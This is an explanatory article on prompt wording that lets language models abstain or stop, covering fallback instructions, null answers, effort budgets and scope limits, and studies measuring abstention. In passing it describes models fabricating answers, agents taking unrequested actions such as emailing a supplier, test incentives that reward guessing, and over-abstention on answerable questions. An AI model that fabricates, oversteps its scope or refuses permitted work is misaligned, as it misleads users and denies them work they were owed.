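# Prompts that let a language model stop: fallback instructions, null answers, effort budgets and scope limits

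## What are these prompt features, and why would a model need them?

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to other text, called a prompt. Most of a prompt describes a task, but some prompts also say what the model should do if information is missing, the work takes too long, or the next step would go further than the user wanted. Developers add these instructions mainly to prevent fabrication, but also to prevent actions that nobody asked for. Fabrication is content that the model presents as fact or as finished work without support from the source, the model's knowledge or what the model did.

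Suppose a company asks a model for the end date of a supply contract. The contract began on 1 March 2024, clause 9 lets either side leave on 60 days' notice, and no end date appears anywhere in it. The bare request is "Give the end date of this contract." That wording presupposes a date, and a model may well supply one, say 28 February 2027, which will look like every other date in the company's spreadsheet. Here is the same request with each of four features added:

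| Feature | Words added to the request | A reply that complies |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback instruction | "If the contract gives no end date, write 'No end date stated' and quote the clause on termination." | "No end date stated", then the text of clause 9 |
| Null answer | "Return the field end_date as a date or as null." | end_date: null |
| Effort budget | "Search the contract folder at most three times, then report what you found." | After three searches, a report that none of the files found gives an end date |
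| Scope limit | "Read this contract only. Do not edit it, open other files or write to the supplier." | Any answer at all, so long as the model has left the contract, the other files and the supplier alone |

A *fallback instruction* specifies what the model should do if it cannot complete the task as asked. It directly targets fabrication, such as an invented date, by giving the model an alternative. The model can instead reply with a fixed phrase, ask the user a question, give a partial result or hand back the whole task.

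A *null answer* is a permitted response that carries no content, such as "I don't know", null, an empty list or "none of these". Null answers are meant to prevent forced filling, where a model puts something in a slot just because the form has one. Fallback instructions often tell the model to return a null answer, but either feature can occur without the other. A form may accept null without any instruction on when to use it, and a fallback instruction may specify a response with plenty of content, as in clause 9.

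Software can make forced filling worse. OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature holds a model's reply to a fixed set of fields. Developers must mark every field as required, and the model returns a value for each. If end_date has to be a date, the model has no valid way to report that there is none. OpenAI's documentation shows how to avoid this by declaring that a field may hold either a value or null. It also warns that a model will try to fill the fields even when the input is unrelated to them, and suggests asking in the prompt for empty values in that case.

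Null does lose some information, because the company cannot tell whether the contract has no end date or the model failed to find one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* makes a related point, that missing evidence should not automatically become a factual "no".

An *effort budget* is a limit, written into the prompt, on tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), tool calls, time or attempts. It matters mostly for agents. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine, a shell or a file editor, and an agent in search of a date that does not exist could go on opening files for a long time. The budget targets that waste. Whether it also reduces fabrication is much less clear, because a bare limit fixes when the model stops and leaves open what it should write then. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* has a sample budget of "an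 absolute maximum of 2 tool calls", together with a request for a quick answer "even if it might not be fully correct". OpenAI calls the latter clause an escape hatch, and what it permits is an answer from a model that is still unsure. (The same sample does let the model go back to the user with its findings and open questions if it needs more time.)

A *scope limit* is wording that specifies which actions, files or topics a task includes or excludes. It is meant to prevent out-of-scope actions, which the user neither asked for nor authorised, and over-editing, or changing more of an existing text or program than the task requires. Without one, an agent that finds no end date in a contract might insert a plausible date or email the supplier to ask.

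A prompt can combine several of these features in a few lines. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* includes a template for tool use that caps the number of retries (an effort budget), forbids actions with side effects (a scope limit) and asks for "a clear structured failure" if a required result is still missing (a fallback instruction).

Any of this wording can go in the user's message or in the system prompt, which is text that a developer sets before the conversation and that applies throughout it. In an example from a 2024 version of Anthropic's *Minimizing hallucinations*, written for users of the company's Claude models, the system prompt tells the model to say "I don't know" or "I'm not sure" whenever it lacks a confident answer. The user's message then asks for the capital of Burkina Faso, a question the model ought to answer. A fallback in a system prompt applies to every question users send,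 including the easy ones, so it risks over-abstention, where the model declines questions it would have answered correctly.

### Three reasons to stop

Sometimes a correct answer exists, but the model cannot reliably produce it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to give a date only "if you know". In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Three attempts with one model can't show how often this happens, but they do show a weakness in this kind of wording. A condition like "if you know" can only work if the model's output depends on whether it knows. The same problem can arise when the model lacks access to the information it needs. Google's prompting guide for the Gemini 3 models describes a model that is asked to open a live web page, cannot do so, and makes up plausible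 content "in an attempt to satisfy the request".

Sometimes the question has no answer, as with the contract. The model may have read every clause and be rightly certain that there is no date, so an instruction that applies only "if you are unsure" might not apply. The sample wording in *Reduce hallucinations*, Anthropic's newer page on the subject, covers both situations, since it applies if the model is unsure about any aspect or if the report it is reading lacks the necessary information.

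A model may also lack the authority to act, however confident it is. The agent trying to email the supplier may be right that the supplier knows the date, but it still doesn't have permission to write. OpenAI recommends a short policy that ties permission to the kind of request. If the user wants something explained, reviewed or diagnosed, the model reads the relevant material and reports. If the user wants something fixed, the model may make local changes within the task and run non-destructive checks without asking. It needs confirmation before making purchases, taking destructive actions, changing outside systems or materially expanding the task.

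These situations need different remedies. More searching can fix a lack of knowledge, but it can't find a date that nobody wrote down, and only someone with the right to decide can give a missing authorisation. A prompt that covers one of these situations may not help with the others.

### Why a model tends to answer anyway

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech give a two-part explanation. The first part is that errors arise during pretraining, when a model learns the statistical patterns of a very large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only by seeing it often enough. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong right after pretraining.

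The other part concerns why later training does not remove the habit, which depends on how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If the model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing scores higher whenever *p* is above zero. Students who leave no blanks on a multiple-choice exam follow the same reasoning.

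Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One admits it doesn't know the remaining 30 and scores 70. The other guesses at all 30, gets 3 right, and scores 73. The second model ranks higher on the leaderboard even though it gave 27 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know." The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a ten-point scale, but even there an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer that contains made-up information. The researchers propose stating a confidence threshold and a penalty for errors in the test instructions.

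The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but its application to real models is less certain. The proof concerns a test-taker that maximises its expected score. Real models acquire the disposition only to the extent that developers train and select them with such scores in mind. This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues support it with an argument about incentives and no training experiment. They write only that optimising for these benchmarks "may" foster the problem.

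Agents face the same incentive. SWE-bench, one of the nine, gives an agent a software problem and checks whether its patch passes a set of tests, so an agent that reports it could not fix the problem scores no better than one that submits a broken patch. This would fit with a bias towards finishing. Developers sometimes reinforce such a bias in the prompt. OpenAI, for example, offers users who want more persistence the line "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty".

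### From reading tests to developers' advice

Researchers worked on the problem before chatbots were common. In 2018 Pranav Rajpurkar, Robin Jia and Percy Liang at Stanford released SQuAD 2.0, a reading test built on Wikipedia passages. An earlier version had about 100,000 questions, all answerable from the passage. SQuAD 2.0 added more than 50,000 unanswerable questions, which crowd workers wrote to look answerable. To score well, a system had to give no answer to those questions.

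With GPT-3, in 2020, developers began using the prompt to tell a model when not to answer. One of OpenAI's sample prompts asked the model to reply "Unknown" to nonsense, trick questions and questions with no clear answer. *Prompts to Reduce Hallucinations*, one practitioner's account, cites a favourite test question of the period, "What year did Tom Hanks go to the moon?", which models often answered with a date. Its remedy is to show the model a few statements labelled true, false or unknown and then have it label new ones, so that "unknown" is one of the ordinary categories.

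The idea then settled into standard advice. Anthropic called it "giving Claude an out" in 2024, and Microsoft has a tip under nearly the same name, which recommends alternative paths for tasks that the model may fail to complete. (Terms vary between companies. Google's *Prompt design strategies* uses "fallback response" for the reply a user gets when a safety filter steps in, which is a different thing from a fallback instruction.)

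Anthropic still lists permission to say "I don't know" first among its basic strategies. Its other sample prompts apply the same idea to smaller units of text. A model reviewing a privacy policy should write "No relevant quotes found" if it finds none. A model drafting a press release should delete any claim it can't find a quotation to support and leave empty brackets in its place.

Google recommends that the model first check whether it has the information or access it needs. If it cannot verify this, it should "state 'No Info' and STOP". Google also warns that a broad "do not infer" or "do not guess" can lead Gemini 3 to fail at basic logic and arithmetic. For example, if the supply contract had stated a start date and a term of 24 months, a model told not to infer might have reported that there was no end date instead of calculating it. Google advises allowing calculation and deduction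 from the text while ruling out outside knowledge. Oddly, a sample prompt later in Google's guide, for work that must stick to a supplied context, tells the model not to "assume or infer from the provided facts".

The prompt template in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guide ends with a section headed "Stop rules", which covers when to retry, fall back, abstain, ask or stop. For its newest models, OpenAI is also concerned about stopping too early. According to its *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask the user a question, and it may stop where the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. The sample prompts therefore ask for a bias towards action and tell the model not to settle for a partial solution, with an exception for steps that are clearly destructive or irreversible. The samples on initiative don't include an instruction for a goal that turns out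 to be unreachable, as with the agent sent to find the date in the contract, so a developer who copies them would need to add one.

This advice comes from companies that know their models well, but it isn't evidence that the wording works. Anthropic states that permission to admit uncertainty "can drastically reduce false information" but gives no figures or comparison, and doesn't say how many correct answers are lost as a result. Google gives no measurements for "No Info" either. Microsoft calls prompt writing "more of an art than a science" and notes that it does not recommend using the techniques on its page with reasoning models such as GPT-5, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

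Prompt wording that suits one model can also work poorly with a newer one. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, had a prompt that urged thoroughness in gathering information. OpenAI reports that it worked well with older models but made GPT-5 search repeatedly on small tasks that needed no searching. Extra instructions may also lower a model's scores and increase its token use. The only relevant figures in this guidance come from OpenAI, which found in a sample of internal tests with coding agents that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% and cut token use by 41 to 66%. OpenAI treats those ranges as directional, and they don't isolate the effect of instructions about stopping. Still, they give developers some reason to want evidence that a fallback instruction helps before including it in a prompt.

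## How is the effect of such a prompt measured?

To find out whether a fallback instruction works, a researcher can put the same questions to the same model twice, once with the instruction and once without it. Everything else stays the same, including the model's settings and the scoring rule, and the researcher compares the two replies to each question. (The design also suits other tasks, but the scorer then has to know whether an empty field is correct, whether an agent's action was out of scope or whether a code edit was necessary.)

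Pairing matters because questions differ widely in difficulty. If one batch of questions came with the instruction and another without it, a gap between their results might only mean that one batch was harder.

A gap can also arise by chance, and the usual check for paired yes-or-no results is McNemar's test. The researcher drops every question that came out the same way in both runs, since it carries no information about the difference, then counts how many of the rest were answered correctly only with the first prompt and how many only with the second. If the wording made no difference, each of these questions would be equally likely to fall in either group. The test gives the probability, *p*, of a split at least as lopsided as the real one under that assumption. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, notes that such a test is more sensitive than an unpaired one because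 it controls for the difficulty of each item.

*Verifiers in the Loop* (2026) reports a test in which a system for translating computer code translated the same 100 programs with and without one component. Seventeen programs compiled only with the component and 6 only without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.035). For another component the split was 13 to 7, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time (*p* = 0.263). The paper estimates that 100 items reliably reveal only differences of about ten percentage points or more. A developer who tries a fallback instruction on 30 contracts and sees no difference therefore has very little evidence about whether the instruction works.

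A fallback instruction may reduce right answers as well as wrong ones, so it makes sense to test its effect on each separately.

Some answers also change between runs of the same prompt. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models true/false logic questions and added "Unknown" as a third choice, although every question had a definite answer. When they repeated the questions that models had answered with "Unknown", the models abstained in all three repeats on 66% of them. That is far more consistent than chance, but on the remaining third, a single run could have produced either an abstention or an answer.

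As a control similar to a placebo, the same researchers replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, such as "Cerulean", and the models chose it almost as often. The effect of offering "Unknown" therefore seems to come largely from having a third option, though without this control it could easily have been attributed to the word's meaning.

### Why fewer wrong answers prove little

A model that replies "I don't know" to every question is useless, but it never gives a wrong answer, so it gets a perfect score on some metrics. *PhantomBench* (2026), for example, defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of queries on which it does not abstain, so a model that always abstains has a rate of zero.

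A test needs at least two numbers. *Coverage* is the share of questions that the model answers, and the *false-answer rate* is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions and 20 of those answers are wrong, its coverage is 0.80 and its false-answer rate is 0.25.

Counting only right answers, which Kalai and colleagues criticised, has a similar flaw, because it treats abstentions and wrong answers alike. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of how well models describe people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each matched the reference descriptions in 38.80% of their responses. But Llama hallucinated in 30.00% of cases and Gemma in 58.67%. By subtraction, Llama abstained on about 31% of the questions and Gemma on less than 3%.

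Llama is probably better here, but some of the 31% may have been questions that it would have answered correctly. Coverage and the false-answer rate don't measure how many. To measure over-abstention, a researcher has to find out what the model would have said on those questions.

### Forcing a guess after each abstention

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, use a two-stage protocol to check whether an abstention prevented an error or withheld a correct answer. In the first stage, the model either answers or says "I don't know". In the second, if it abstained, it must give its best guess, which doesn't count as an answer.

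The main test set is PopQA, which has 14,267 factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. Every question has a known answer, so the only reason to abstain is that the model may not know it. The plain prompt asks the model to answer the question. The fallback prompt also tells the model that if it truly doesn't know the answer, it should first say "I don't know" and then guess.

The results for GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, are easiest to follow as counts out of 1,000 questions. The counts here are arithmetic from the rates that Zong and colleagues report. With the plain prompt, the model answers about 970 questions and gets 453 right and 517 wrong. With permission to say "I don't know", it answers only 290, of which 226 are right and 64 wrong. The forced guesses then show what lay behind the 710 abstentions:

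| With permission, per 1,000 questions | Model answered | Model abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer or forced guess is right | 226 | 257 | 483 |
| Answer or forced guess is wrong | 64 | 453 | 517 |
| Total | 290 | 710 | 1,000 |

The false-answer rate fell from 0.533 to 0.220, which sounds like a great success. The table shows its price, and two more measures express it:

- The *error capture rate* is the share of would-be errors on which the model abstained. Here it is 453 out of 517, or about 0.88.
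- *Correct-answer retention* is the share of would-be correct answers that the model actually gave. Here it is 226 out of 483, or about 0.47.

Zong and colleagues combine the two as

*J* = error capture rate + correct-answer retention − 1.

For GPT-5 mini this comes to about 0.345. The formula has long been used in medical testing to measure how well a test separates the sick from the healthy, and here it measures how well abstention separates wrong answers from right ones. A model that always abstains captures every error but retains no correct answers, so its *J* is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A model that never abstains also scores 0, and one that abstains at random scores 0 on average. A model gets a positive score only if it abstains more often when it would be wrong, and a perfect model scores 1.

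Whether the permission is worth having also depends on how much harm an error does, which *J* doesn't measure. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points. The plain prompt then scores 453 − 517*c* and the prompt with permission scores 226 − 64*c*. With permission, the model gives 227 fewer right answers and 453 fewer wrong ones, so the permission raises the score when *c* is more than 227/453, or about half a point. If *c* is more than about 3.5 (226/64), even the prompt with permission scores below zero, and the user would be better off without the model.

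These thresholds are arithmetic from the paper's rates and don't appear in it as results. They are also approximate. Another table in the paper gives the plain prompt a false-answer rate of 0.523 instead of 0.533, which would move the lower threshold to about 0.53. (The appendix also lists the model behind the name GPT-5 mini as "openai/gpt-5.5". This may be a slip, but it leaves some doubt about which model produced the numbers.)

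Two other models responded very differently to the same words. Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite kept a coverage of 0.704, and its false-answer rate fell from 0.444 to 0.325. Per 1,000 questions, it lost about 80 right answers and avoided about 215 wrong ones, so the permission improves the total score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.37 times the credit for a right one. This is a better trade-off than GPT-5 mini's, although Gemini's *J* is lower, at 0.306.

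Meta's Llama-3-8B almost stopped answering. Its coverage was 0.002, or about 30 answers in the whole test. Its false-answer rate fell from 0.683 to 0.121, the lowest of any model or method in the comparison, so choosing by that rate alone would have selected the least useful configuration. Its *J* was 0.006.

The protocol doesn't isolate the effect of permission to abstain, because the prompt that gives this permission also tells the model that it will have to guess afterward in the same response. The model may say "I don't know" more often when it can still give an answer, in which case an ordinary fallback instruction would produce fewer abstentions. The guess is also an imperfect substitute for the answer the model would have given under the plain prompt, because instructions can affect the guesses themselves. In one of the paper's other experiments, a change to the instructions raised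 the share of wrong answers over all questions, including forced guesses, from 0.555 to 0.614.

A separate run avoids the first of these problems. Ling and colleagues took the questions on which their models had chosen "Unknown", removed that option and asked again. The models got about 66% right, from which Ling and colleagues concluded that the models could have answered. This slightly overstates the result, because guessing gets 50% on true/false questions, so a model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same.

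### Which part of the prompt does the work?

I-CALM is also the name of a longer prompt, which Zong and colleagues designed to make abstention more accurate. It opens with five general principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". Besides permitting the model to abstain, it asks for the model's confidence as a number between 0 and 1 and lists payoffs of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and +0.4 for "I don't know".

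To see what each component contributes, the researchers removed them one at a time. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA:

| Prompt | Coverage | False-answer rate | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete I-CALM prompt | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Without stated confidence | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Without principles | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

The row without stated confidence has the lowest false-answer rate and also the lowest *J*. When the prompt didn't ask for a confidence number, the model abstained on three quarters of the questions and withheld many correct answers. Asking for the number made it answer more than twice as often.

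Zong and colleagues report that the announced payoff for abstaining had the strongest effect. In one test, they built up the prompt in steps. With only stated confidence and payoffs for right and wrong answers, GPT-5 mini had a *J* of 0.212. Adding the +0.4 payoff for abstaining raised *J* to 0.381, and adding the principles raised it to 0.444.

They also tried extreme payoffs. Changing the penalty for a wrong answer from −1 to −100 hardly changed the false-answer rate (from 0.418 to 0.425). Raising the payoff for abstaining from +0.4 to +40 lowered the rate to 0.285, but the model was clearly not working out its best strategy. When abstaining earns 40 points and a correct answer earns 1, it should never answer, yet GPT-5 mini still gave about two thirds of the answers it would have got right.

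The claim about the strongest lever fits GPT-5 mini better than the other models. For Gemini, the payoff for abstaining raised *J* only from 0.216 to 0.224, and the principles then raised it to 0.380. The researchers acknowledge that the principles also made the larger difference for Llama. Even for GPT-5 mini, removing the stated confidence lowered *J* more than removing all the payoffs did. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the payoff for abstaining influenced GPT-5 mini far more than either of the other two payoffs did.

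A fair comparison between prompts should also hold coverage constant, since almost any prompt can lower its false-answer rate by making the model answer less often. Zong and colleagues compared I-CALM with a simpler method that needs no payoffs or principles. It collects a stated confidence for every answer and keeps the most confident ones until coverage is the same. They report that I-CALM improved *J* over this method by 28.7% on average, but results varied widely by model. Their figures work out to a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini, a gain of 16% for Gemini and a gain of 78% for Llama, the oldest of the three.

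Results also depend on how hard the questions are. On TriviaQA, GPT-5 mini was wrong only 14.5% of the time with the plain prompt, and the whole I-CALM prompt lowered that to 13.6%. On SimpleQA-Verified, whose questions were chosen because models tend to fail them, the plain permission to say "I don't know" cut the same model's coverage to 0.157, and 82% of the answers it still gave were wrong. A single percentage for the effect of permission would therefore mean little without the model and the test set.

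### What can distort the result

Most experiments test one wording of a fallback instruction and treat it as representative of every wording. This is risky because paraphrasing a question can change a model's individual answers even when its average accuracy stays stable, according to the studies reviewed in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026). *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) therefore recommends testing models on several paraphrases of each item.

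However, *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and found that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts came from rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer as wrong if it uses a synonym. With better scoring, the models' results varied less across prompts than earlier work had suggested. Zong and colleagues likewise found that paraphrasing one of their prompts left GPT-4o mini's error rate at about 0.62. But for fallback instructions, the sensitivity that matters is in coverage, which this error rate doesn't measure. The rate covers all questions, including forced guesses, so it could stay at 0.62 even if one paraphrase produced twice as many abstentions as another.

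A related mistake is to change several instructions at once and credit the result to one of them. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of questions about images, compares a standard prompt with an "extreme" version that includes a warning of terrible consequences, a claim that the developer will go to prison over mistakes, a demand to answer only if "super confident", and permission to answer "I Don't Know". If abstention rises, any of the four could be responsible.

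*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested how models weigh evidence after a claim has already been made in the conversation. With neutral evidence, a confident statement of the claim in the assistant's own voice lowered abstention by 31.9 points for Google's Gemma, compared with no claim. A user who insisted on the claim raised abstention by 41.3 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss. These results don't establish that pressure from users makes models cautious, because the speaker and the wording changed together. The insisting user also asked the model to confirm the claim, and a reply that it could not do so counted as abstaining. The paper acknowledges that its design can't separate these possible causes.

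The remedy is to test the instructions in every combination. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tests all 27 combinations of its format, persona and urgency instructions on 164 programming problems with five models. This took 22,140 evaluations, which helps explain why few researchers test every combination.

In large tests, another language model usually judges whether a reply is an abstention, and these judges vary in quality. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), an automatic detector found 43 abstentions in 100 replies where the majority of human readers found 33. Most of the false alarms were replies that hedged at length and then gave a definite answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), the judge and the human agreed 84% of the time, and in 10 of the 16 disagreements only the judge labeled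 the reply an abstention.

The latter paper accepts this bias because the bias doesn't favour any particular model. But it could matter a great deal when comparing prompts, because a fallback instruction may well make a model hedge more even when it goes on to answer. The judge would then count more false abstentions with the instruction than without it, and the instruction would look more effective than it was. Some judges are more accurate. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests agents, the judge disagreed with the human majority on only 4 of 200 replies, though all four errors were again false abstentions and the human raters were the paper's authors. With outside raters, the judge erred on 2 of 80 replies, once in each direction.

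A simple program can count abstentions by searching for a fixed phrase, but this can bias the comparison too. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) gave three older OpenAI models 100 questions with no supporting text and counted a reply as an abstention only if it began with "abstain". Without an instruction to abstain, all three models scored 0%. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored 100% and GPT-3.5 scored 62%. Some of the increase may come from the scoring. A model that hasn't been told to write "abstain" is unlikely to begin its reply with that word, so the rule would have missed a plain "I don't know" in the run without the instruction.

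A larger limitation of that experiment is that it scored abstaining as the correct response to all 100 questions. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with real answers. Hintsanen nevertheless counted any answer as a hallucination, even a true one, so a model that always abstained would have scored 100%.

Hintsanen's other test had 50 questions, ten of which were answerable from the text provided. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini no longer gave any unsupported answers, but each wrongly abstained on one of the ten answerable questions. The 100-question test could not have produced this sign of over-abstention. However, one in ten is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

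PopQA has the opposite limitation. All its questions have answers, so it can't show whether the model would notice that a contract has no end date. A test of a fallback instruction for contracts would need plenty of contracts with an end date and plenty without, with errors reported separately for each group.

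## Does permission to say "I don't know" reduce invented answers?

Permission to say "I don't know" usually reduces invented answers in the few experiments that compare the same models with and without it. The reason is less clear. The model may have become better at recognizing questions it would get wrong, or it may only have become less willing to answer.

The effect may also depend on whether the model lacks the knowledge, the question has no answer or the document doesn't contain it.

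### When the model doesn't know the answer

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give a good example of plain permission to say "I don't know". Their ordinary prompt tells a model to answer a factual question from its own knowledge, as concisely as possible. A second version adds the guideline "If you are uncertain or don't know the answer, answer 'I don't know'" and lists "I don't know" among the sample answers. Running both prompts on the same model would have come close to isolating the effect of permission, but the researchers gave the second version only to models they had trained to abstain, so the training and the wording changed together.

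Zong and colleagues did compare prompts on the same model, and plain permission sharply reduced both GPT-5 mini's false-answer rate and its coverage. What Zhang and colleagues add is a formula for working out how much of such a drop comes from good choices. If permission changes only whether the model answers, and not what it would have answered, the formula reduces to

*r* = (*r*₀ − (1 − *c*) × *g*) / *c*

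where *r* is the false-answer rate, *r*₀ is what that rate would be if the model answered everything, *c* is coverage, and *g* is the share of abstentions that withheld a wrong answer.

Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong if it answered them all, but it abstains on 50. If it picks those 50 at random, about 20 of the withheld answers would have been wrong, so *g*, the share of abstentions that withhold a wrong answer, is about 0.4. About 20 of the 50 answers it gives are also wrong, so the false-answer rate is still about 40%. But false answers per 100 questions asked fall from 40 to about 20, which looks like a large improvement even though the model abstained at random. If 35 of the 50 abstentions withheld a wrong answer instead, only 5 of the 50 answers given would be wrong, or 10%.

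For GPT-5 mini, *g* is about 0.64. Abstaining at random would have given 0.52, and abstaining on the same number of perfectly chosen questions would have given 0.73. Permission to abstain therefore led that model to abstain better than at random, but it achieved only a little over half of the possible improvement over random abstention.

Zhang and colleagues used their formula to test whether training a model to abstain makes it better at choosing when to do so. They compared TruthRL, a method that rewards models for right answers and penalises wrong ones more than abstentions, with untrained models paired with a separate program that withheld their least confident answers. The best confidence measure in the comparison samples ten more answers to the question and checks how much their meanings vary. Averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.6% of the program's abstentions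 withheld a wrong answer, compared with 84.3% of the trained models' abstentions. The trained models still had lower false-answer rates overall, because they knew or recalled more answers.

A simpler measure, the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, reached only 59.5%. (None of these percentages is comparable with GPT-5 mini's 64%, because *g* also depends on how hard the questions are and how many the model declines.) The comparison lacks the condition most relevant to a developer writing a prompt, in which a model not trained to abstain gets permission to do so and nothing else. It does show that such models can provide good information about when to abstain.

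### When the question has no answer

The broadest test of unanswerable questions is the work of a team at Meta. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, together with answerable ones, and ran them on 20 models. They sorted the questions into six scenarios. The last column gives the share of unanswerable questions on which Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, abstained:

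| Scenario | Example | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | An unsolved scientific problem | 0.79 |
| False premise | "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" | 0.53 |
| Stale | A question about current affairs whose answer has changed since the model's training | 0.95 |
| Subjective | A moral dilemma with no generally accepted solution | 0.73 |
| Underspecified context | A maths problem without the figures needed to solve it | 0.69 |
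| Underspecified intent | A question that depends on the country but doesn't name one | 0.82 |

Abstention here includes asking for clarification, correcting the premise and giving several possible answers, as well as saying "I don't know". A small Llama model judged the replies and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, so slight differences between models mean little.

Qwen 2.5 32B had the best average score, 0.71, and GPT-4o averaged 0.69. Model size made almost no difference, with Llama 3.1 averaging 0.68 at 405 billion parameters and 0.66 at 8 billion. The kind of question mattered far more. Models were nearly perfect on one set of questions about unknowable things, but they almost never abstained on medical questions from which the researchers had removed all information about the patient.

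Kirichenko and colleagues then wrote a system prompt to encourage abstention. It tells the model to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing if there isn't enough evidence for a definite answer. If a question is nonsensical, underspecified or based on a false assumption, the model should ask the user for clarification. If the question lists possible answers, it should choose one only when it has enough information. The prompt also covers matters such as the model's knowledge cutoff, its lack of personal opinions and its inability to browse the internet, and ends with a reminder that the model is "first and foremost" a helpful assistant.

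This prompt raised abstention on unanswerable questions for both ordinary and reasoning models. The size of the gain is hard to state because the paper plots it without giving a number. The result may also overstate the effect of permission alone. The prompt describes most of the situations that the benchmark tests, from false assumptions to missing details, so it resembles a fallback instruction from a developer who knows in advance what will go wrong. A simple "say 'I don't know' if you are unsure" might raise abstention less.

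The paper reports that the prompt caused no significant loss of precision, the share of the model's abstentions that were on unanswerable questions. This is reassuring, but precision isn't very sensitive to abstaining on answerable questions. On a test with 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions, a model that abstains on 70 of the unanswerable ones and 7 of the answerable ones has a precision of 70/77, or 0.91. If a new prompt raises those numbers to 90 and 15, precision falls only to 90/105, or 0.86, even though the model now declines more than twice as many answerable questions.

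AbstentionBench also covers reasoning models. The researchers compared two of them with the ordinary models from which they were made:

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| The same, with DeepSeek R1 reasoning training | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| The same, with s1.1 reasoning training | 0.43 | 0.80 |

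The paper describes this as an average drop of 24%, but the table shows a drop of 24 percentage points, or about 35% in relative terms. The models did worse even in maths and science, which much of their reasoning training covered, often because they made up the missing part of a problem and then solved it. Giving s1.1 more room to reason made it more accurate on answerable questions, but it abstained no more often on unanswerable ones, and sometimes less.

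Reasoning training may not always have this effect. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, averaged 0.66, close to GPT-4o. In another series of models, whose training stages the researchers could test separately, the stage that rewarded correct answers to maths problems lowered abstention only from 0.53 to 0.51 in the small model and from 0.67 to 0.66 in the large one. All the models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how often a current model abstains.

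In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, maths problems that can't be solved, for instance because a key quantity is missing. The prompt told the models to use only the information provided, to make no additional assumptions, and to reply "I don't know" and explain why if they believed that a problem was unsolvable or lacked information.

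The models often failed to abstain on unsolvable problems, even though the prompt permitted it. They abstained on 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems in a set derived largely from competition problems, and on 31% to 82% of those in a set of simpler word problems. Every run included the permission, so these results don't show how much it helped, but they show that a clear and specific instruction can still fail most of the time.

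Some failures were fabrications. In one example, a model added a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentioned, then computed an answer. More often, the models ran out of tokens before reaching a conclusion. The weakest model abstained on 17% of the competition problems, invented an answer to 28% and reached no conclusion on the remaining 55%. For Qwen3-8B, the shares were 47%, 17% and 36%. A missing answer would be much less likely to mislead a user than an invented one, but it still wastes time and money.

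### When the document lacks the answer

For questions about a supplied text, the before-and-after figures come from the small study by Hintsanen, whose larger test without any text had the scoring problems described earlier. The small one has 50 questions in five groups of ten. Here is how often GPT-4o mini gave an answer where the correct response was to abstain:

| Ten questions each | No instruction | Told to abstain if evidence is insufficient |
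|---|---|---|
| The text contains the answer | 0 | 0 (but 1 wrongful abstention) |
| The text is empty or lacks the answer | 1 | 0 |
| The text is on the right topic but lacks the answer | 3 | 0 |
| There is no answer, and the prompt demands a confident one | 5 | 0 |
| Two sources contradict each other | 10 | 0 |

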